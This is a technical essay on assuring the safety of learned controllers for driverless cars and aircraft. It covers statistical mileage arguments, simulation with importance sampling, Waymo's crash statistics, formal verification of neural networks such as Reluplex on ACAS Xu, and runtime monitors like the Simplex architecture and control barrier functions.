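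A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed, and can make the method much stricter than the classical rule. The theorem also uses a floor, the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, and Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an example. With that floor, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with about 435 million under the classical rule. The number is so high because, in the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal.

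Like the classical rule, it assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends it to cases in which one failure makes the next more or less likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

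The result depends most on θ. One of the method's developers acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Strigini (2025) points out in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses that claim accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong. An assessor should therefore be able to justify a θ of 90% from the history of similar claims, which is short for learned controllers.

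### How simulation reduces the burden

Simulated driving is inexpensive, and engineers can fill it with difficult situations. As an invented example, suppose the car ahead brakes violently in 1 of 100,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, and a learned controller crashes in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then 1 in 10 million encounters, so a simulator that reproduced ordinary traffic would need an average of 10 million runs to produce one crash.

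In importance sampling, engineers make the dangerous event more common and then correct for having done so. If the car ahead brakes violently in half the runs, 10,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Violent braking is now 50,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, so each crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash:

50 × (1/50,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million

In general, the weight of each run is Pr(x)/Q(x), where Pr(x) is how often situation x occurs in use and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the simulator. The estimate is valid if Pr(x) is right and every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulator. If drivers actually brake violently once in 10,000 encounters, the estimate is ten times too low, and extra runs make it more precise without correcting the error. When weights are very large, a single crash in a situation the simulator rarely produces can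 also dominate the result.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures more efficiently but does not estimate the failure rate, because it deliberately seeks out failures and does not weight the results to correct for this. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to look for failures in a new aircraft collision-avoidance system. A search program chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise and the other aircraft's manoeuvres. It earns a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely route to an accident. Engineers get a sequence of events that they can study and correct. If the program finds no failures, the controller may be good or the search may have been too weak.

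Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues (2023) used learned adversarial traffic and still obtained a valid estimate of the crash rate. They trained simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, omitting long uneventful stretches to concentrate on safety-critical moments. The simulated drivers behave like those in recorded traffic most of the time and attempt a dangerous manoeuvre only when it is likely to matter. The researchers know how probable each manoeuvre is both in their model of ordinary traffic and in the test, so they can weight the crashes as in importance sampling. In trials with a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks, they reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on their model of how people drive.

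Engineers can measure part of the gap between a simulator and the world. They can recreate a recorded drive and check whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment as the real one, or compare a detector's miss rate on real and simulated images of the same scenes. They can also compare how often fairly common events occur on the road and in the simulator. If cars brake hard 30 times per 1,000 miles on the road but only 20 times in the simulator (invented figures), the simulator underestimates hard braking by a third. There are too few fatal crashes for such a comparison, so engineers have to assume that a gap measured on common events also holds for rare ones.

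Before Waymo had driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but crashes caused by human drivers cannot include new kinds that only a learned controller would cause.

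### The operating record of driverless cars

The most extensive published record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo analyzed the record itself, using crash reports it must file with NHTSA and methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. It also releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

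| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in this table use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and are based on the 3, 80 and 183 crashes implied by Waymo's figures. The calculation takes the human rates as exact, so the intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison with human drivers.

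The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by miles driven would understate an individual driver's risk by more than 40%.

The improvement varies widely between types of crash. This table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance:

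| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the Waymo car was the one hit. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. This method needs no mileage data and cannot establish crash rates, but its results are consistent with Waymo's earlier findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

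One objection is that Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, a share it acknowledges may differ between cities. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

A stronger objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that addressed the age of the cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in recent-model cars, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. Waymo says it cannot make a similar comparison with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

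The record also covers limited conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The analysis leaves out freeways, and the cities get little snow. The human data cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Waymo also pools all its software versions. Its first large comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the overall result has changed little, but one bad version that drove relatively few miles might not show up in the pooled average.

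The evidence is weakest for deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. The distance is just short of the 275 million miles they required without a death, so even a perfect record would not be enough. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

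### Whether it is enough to beat human drivers

The case for accepting a measured improvement rests on the harm already avoided. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. It also cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo says some medical professionals regard its record as a public health breakthrough. The argument is also attractive for learned controllers because a count of injuries is valid even if no one can explain the network's weights.

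But the count could not inform the decision to let the first cars onto the road, because those miles had not yet been driven. An average can also hide a greater danger to one group. If a detector often missed people in wheelchairs, for example, there might be too few of them to affect the total. A bad update could also introduce the same dangerous behavior across the whole fleet overnight, whereas human drivers do not all develop a bad habit on the same day. And a good average does not excuse a manufacturer for leaving a known fault uncorrected when it is easy to fix.

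Waymo decides on each release through a separate safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, rather than treating the reduction as proof that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process. This is the right division because the record is a strong reason to let the present service continue on the streets where Waymo collected it, but much weaker evidence for a new software version or for a city with snow.

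## Proving properties of a neural-network controller

Testing covers the inputs that engineers chose or that happened to occur. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tried. The usual claim has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For a learned braking controller, X could be every combination of a distance under 20 metres and a closing speed above 10 metres per second, and Y could be every command that applies at least half the braking force. Engineers call this work neural-network verification. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

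A proof about a frozen model does not depend on how often each input occurs, so distribution shift cannot invalidate it as long as the inputs stay inside X.

### Bounds and case splits

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Many networks use the ReLU, max(0, ·), as their non-linear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

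The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron's output, layer by layer. Here, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance of x from zero. The method allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

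Case splitting removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron gives 0 and y equals x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, and the two cases cover the whole region.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Both lines are written in terms of the shared input x, so x cancels when they are added and the sum is exactly 1. Modern tools propagate lines like these, but in a deep network the lines become less precise at every layer, so the tools still have to split.

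Proofs take a lot of computation because of splitting. Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 10 such neurons give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. In practice, the number of cases often grows much more slowly. A neuron needs no split if the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative, and each split narrows the ranges of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

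### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The method was tested on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The system's decision table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total produce a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any distance or angle in its range,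 so faults could remain between the tested points.

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a neuron's output temporarily disagree with its input, then repairs the disagreement, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs. The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. This table shows seven of them:

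| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 | 110 for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3 |
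| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |

The researchers proved the other three properties, each for a single network. The last counterexample in the table confirmed a disagreement with the decision table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

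The 35 failures of the second property occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. In this case, the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The proof could not determine whether the networks or the requirement was wrong. Anyone who drops a requirement after a network has failed it should have a reason independent of the failure.

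Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness, meaning that the advice stays the same if each input changes by no more than a small amount δ. At one test point, the advice could change with δ = 0.05 but not with δ = 0.025. Many later proofs about image networks also establish local robustness.

### Collisions despite proven properties

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions, but preventing them is not one of the ten properties. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop, which includes the networks and the motion of both aircraft. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

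They worked backwards from collisions:

1. They defined a near collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.
2. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing.
3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
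4. They kept only the earlier positions from which the network would really have given the advisory in question. To check this, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs, and ran the network on each.
5. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. A chain that reached this distance was a complete route from a safe start to a near collision.

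The search usually found such a route in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks also let the aircraft come too close.

In one encounter, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but did not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees although its direction had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

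Proofs about single outputs did not exclude these encounters because each proof covers only one advisory at one moment. A property can require a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but whether the turn is early enough depends on the aircraft's speed. A left turn and a right turn may each be acceptable alone but cancel out when one follows the other. To rule out a collision, engineers have to prove a property of the whole sequence of advisories and the movement between them.

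Random simulation would have made the failures look less serious. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch at equal height and 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches, when the vertical separation was changing. The fastest aircraft to fail in the equal-height simulations flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second. The averages don't measure how often near collisions would happen in real traffic, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range.

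Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe for part of that range. At 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the aircraft never comes too close to an intruder. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It covers less than a fifth of the full range, which starts at 100 feet per second, and the system fails again at speeds slightly below 1,000.

### Limits for networks alone

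Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

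The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because the size of the input region matters as much. For example, some problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The competition still includes 186 problems based on the ACAS Xu properties. Some of these originally took days, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each so that the whole set fits into six hours.

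The share of problems that verification tools can solve depends on how engineers trained the networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make proofs easier, then gave α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on these networks. It settled 95% of them, by a proof or a counterexample, but ran out of time on 14% of the problems for one network.

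Making these networks easier to verify also reduces their accuracy. The networks had to sort small photographs into ten classes, and the tool had to prove that the answer would stay the same if every pixel changed slightly. When the allowed change was 2 of 255 brightness levels, one network classified 84% of the images correctly and the tool proved 66% robust. When it was 8 levels, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly and the tool proved only 35% robust. Accuracy this low would make a pedestrian detector useless, even if its robustness were proved.

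### Limits for networks in a control loop

A second competition covers learned controllers together with the machines they control. The tools use reachability analysis, which usually works forwards:

1. Start with the set of all states the machine might be in.
2. Calculate bounds on every command the network could give in those states.
3. Calculate bounds on every state the machine could reach before the next command.
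4. Repeat with the new set, and check that it never overlaps with a hazard.

For the proof to be valid, each calculated set must include every state that can occur, so it is usually a little too large. This excess carries over into the next step and grows.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. These are five of the variants:

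| Controller | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 5 s | Proved by all four tools | 0.1 to 3 s |
| Small drone climbing to a set height | 5 s | Proved by two tools, not settled by a third | 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Proved by two tools | 135 s and 412 s |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 6 s | Proved by all four tools | 2 to 33 s |
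| Spacecraft approaching another | 40 s | Not settled | – |

In the longest list of results, at least one tool settled 21 of the 23 variants for the full range of starting states, 14 by proof and 7 by counterexample. That 91% overstates the tools' success, because eight of the 23 variants are versions of one aircraft problem. The two exceptions were the spacecraft and a pole balanced on a cart. One tool proved the pole problem, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide. The spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the calculated set of reachable states grew too fast for a proof.

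The controllers are small, with no more than about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools settled almost exactly the same variants as in 2025. One tool became much faster, cutting a proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but this did not widen the range of problems solved. These results give no reason to think that a proof for an end-to-end driving model is close.

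The two robot controllers have the same number of layers and neurons, but one tool needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This suggests that engineers who want a proof should plan for it before training.

### Learned certificates

Reachability analysis covers a fixed length of time, but a certificate can cover unlimited time by checking a single step. Suppose x is a machine's deviation from its target, and the controller halves it at every step, so the next state is 0.5x. Let V(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the two-neuron network from above, measure the size of the deviation. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and since V(0.5x) = 0.5 · V(x), it falls at every step, so the machine keeps approaching its target. A function with these properties is a Lyapunov certificate. Now suppose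 that wind can change the deviation by as much as 0.4 in either direction at each step, and that a deviation of 2 is a hazard. The machine may no longer settle at the target, but a barrier certificate can show that it stays safe. Let B(x) = V(x) − 1, which is zero or negative whenever the deviation is at most 1. From any such state, the next deviation is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so B is negative after every step. A machine that starts within 1 of its target therefore never reaches 2.

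Engineers may not know a suitable V or B for a real machine, so they train a network to provide one and use a verification tool to check the conditions at every state in a bounded region. If the check fails, the counterexample can guide further training. A barrier certificate can also be used while the machine is running, as part of a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands. The certificate problems in the 2026 competition involve at most six state variables. One of them uses a small trained network in place of a simplified drone's physics, so a proof applies to that approximation and not directly to the drone.

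### What a proof leaves open

A proof needs a region X that can be written down. This is easy for ACAS Xu because distances, speeds and angles have known ranges. For a camera, no formula describes the relevant images, so researchers use substitutes, such as every image within a few brightness levels of a given photograph of a pedestrian. That region contains a vast number of images with faint noise, but none that show the pedestrian a step further on. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers real camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

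A more promising substitute is a second network that generates images. In another benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the tool checks the distance that a perception network estimates from the picture. With only five inputs, the region to check is manageable. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it excludes fog if the generator was never trained to produce it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the limited range of properties that people can express for networks among the field's current challenges.

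Closed-loop proofs also depend on the model of the machine. Sasaki and colleagues include a pendulum whose controller passes if it updates its command every twentieth of a second. The same controller failed when one tool assumed that it reacts continuously. Assumptions about people matter too. In a simplified vertical version of the collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft about 130 feet above an intruder descends at 22.5 feet per second. Two tools proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst. A proof about MCAS would have depended just as much on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

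The arithmetic can also differ, because most proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them, as the Patriot's clock did. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic was too slow, and acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. Two computers can also get slightly different outputs by adding the same numbers in a different order. Until 2026, the rules of the network competition allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The new rules remove the tolerance on inputs and require each counterexample to be tested on one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdict repeatable but does not show what an aircraft's computer would do.

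Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5, if they can show that the rounding error stays below the difference. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem because it only runs the network. If the final product rounds its inputs to the same grid, and engineers run every grid point on the same hardware and software as the product, they check the outputs that the machine will use. This works only for networks with a few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points.

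Verification tools can themselves contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems have known answers so that the organisers can catch false proofs. An AI coding agent did most of the work on the tool that placed second in 2026, over two months. The tool's ranking is good evidence that it solves many problems, but not that every proof is right. Katz and colleagues proposed that tools should also output a proof that a separate program can check. This checker can be much simpler than the tool, so people could review its code line by line.

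## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Proofs are infeasible for most large networks. A runtime monitor deals only with the machine's current state. It has to predict what a backup controller could do next, not what the network will do in general, and engineers can make the backup simple enough to analyse.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. With a learned controller, each cycle has four steps:

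1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying out that command.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the machine carries out the command. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor checks whether the machine could recover after a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why by comparing control with sorting. A program can quickly check that a list is in order, so engineers can use a fast, unverified sorting program as long as a slow, verified one takes over when the check fails. A steering command often can't be checked this way because nobody can say which command was correct, but engineers can still work out whether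 the machine could recover afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

Boeing's 777 airliner applies the idea to hand-written software. Its normal flight-control program is complex, while its secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. While the normal program is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions where the secondary one can keep it stable.

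Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults. A backup that shares memory with the learned controller's program could violate the first requirement, much as corrupted memory could have stopped Toyota's throttle task.

### When to switch

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

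v·t + v²/(2b)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², needs 10 + 33 = 43 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the obstacle is at least that far away. On a wet road, where braking is only 3 m/s², the distance is 10 + 67 = 77 metres.

The guarantee is only as good as the assumed braking. If the monitor assumes 6 m/s² on the wet road, it hands over at 43 metres, and the car covers 10 of them before the brakes act. It then hits the obstacle at

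√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) ≈ 14 metres per second

A monitor that always assumes 3 m/s² avoids this crash, but on a dry road it intervenes 33 metres earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for mobile robots. Its system calculates the safe region for current conditions during operation and chooses between several backup controllers. It kept the robot safe in tests with injected faults and also protected a controller trained by imitation. For the car, this approach would require a reliable way to detect a wet road, which engineers would also have to verify.

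The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but the learned controller may be accelerating it. At 3 m/s² the car would reach 21.5 metres per second before the brakes act, and the required distance would rise from 43 to 49 metres. The monitor must therefore allow for the worst command the learned controller could give in that half second.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine within the subset of safe states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. Engineers can calculate this subset in advance, for example with the certificates used in proofs, or the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every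 step. Calculating it in advance can be intractable for a complex machine, and the result is often smaller than necessary. Simulation scales better but gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Recovery also has to happen in time. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline, so they guarantee only that the machine will recover eventually.

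### Barrier functions and shields

A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and hard on the brakes. With a control barrier function, the monitor can adjust the command instead of replacing it. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. A filter then passes only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that engineers choose. The closer the machine gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses it. For the car, leaving out the delay, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/(2b). The condition then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration a:

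a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

This table gives the limit for a car at 20 metres per second with braking of 6 m/s² and an α of 0.5 per second:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 46.7 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 26.7 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 11.7 | −4.3 |
| 33.3 | 0 | −6.0 |

The filter leaves the learned controller's command alone if it is below the limit, and otherwise reduces it to the limit. A Simplex switch with no delay would do nothing until 33 metres and then brake fully. The filter would start to slow a coasting car at about 73 metres, so it is gentler but interferes earlier.

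Experts disagree about whether Simplex or optimising filters have more trouble with chatter, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex and say that optimising filters avoid it but need more computation, while Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of the filters. Engineers should test for it whichever design they use.

In reinforcement learning, a shield removes unsafe actions from the learner's choices. If a warehouse robot moves one square at a time, for example, the shield blocks any move to a square from which the robot could no longer avoid a person. Engineers can use the shield during training as well as in service, so that the robot does not hit people while it learns. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a shield to correct single actions and switching to the backup controller when the assumptions behind the shield no longer hold. A robot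 trained with a shield never experiences the results of the blocked moves, so engineers cannot assume that it will avoid those moves if they later remove the shield.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The braking rule needs the distance to the obstacle. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the monitor also needs a warning when the estimate is unreliable. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to provide this warning by scoring how closely an input resembles the training data. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its own answer. Other methods compare the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on training examples. If the score falls below a threshold, the backup controller takes over.

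A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. In 2018 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and Rayadurgam Srikant measured both rates for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using photographs from another collection as the unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold to wrongly reject 5% of familiar images. The detector then missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images when it used the network's plain confidence, and 4.3% when it used their improved score.

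Even the better result would be useless in a car if it carried over unchanged. At ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 still produces three or four an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it seems, because successive images are so alike.

A network can also answer correctly on unfamiliar images and make mistakes on ordinary ones, such as a person in a dark coat at dusk.

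### Evidence from aircraft

The F-16 fighter has a backup, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, that has saved lives. The Air Force began installing it in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

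The system works on the Simplex principle, with the pilot as the unverifiable controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin, and intervenes if they meet. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, which makes it easy to check in advance and familiar to pilots. Ground collision is also unusually well suited to monitoring because the ground does not move and the aircraft can measure its own position and speed.

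Engineers have flown a barrier-function filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a constant and h is again the margin of safety. If β is 1, the backup's share of the command is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1 and 100% when h is zero. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, for example by trying to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the filter kept the aircraft between them.

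Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the measured load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the controls took time to respond. This is a small example of the braking-delay problem. Their aircraft model also ignores wind. The tests are good evidence for the filter, and a person trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty network, but the tests did not include a learned controller.

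DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that agents trained by machine learning had flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. Because the pilots were there, the flights cannot show whether an automatic monitor would have been enough. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which shows why developers want to avoid writing a new safety argument for every version.

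According to Hobbs and colleagues, ASTM F3269, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, allows a controller too complex for current certification standards to fly by focusing most of the verification effort on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. The practice also allows several backups side by side, for instance one each for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. Two backups may command conflicting manoeuvres at once, and Hobbs and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how best to combine them.

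### Whether the learned part can change freely

The strongest claim for this approach is that only the monitor and the backup need approval, so engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller freely. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. They add that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

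Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical draft, work out when the claim is true. The monitor must mark out a whole set of permitted commands, and every command in the set must be safe. The learned controller must have no way around the monitor, and engineers must have shown in advance that the backup works. The probability of an accident is then at most

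Γ + Σεₜ + η

where Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever falls outside the range the monitor considers possible, εₜ is the chance that the check at time t goes wrong even though the range is right, and η is the remaining risk in the advance analysis of the machine and its backup. No term depends on the learned controller, so even a malicious replacement could not raise the limit. If the check is a fixed calculation that engineers have proved correct, every εₜ is zero.

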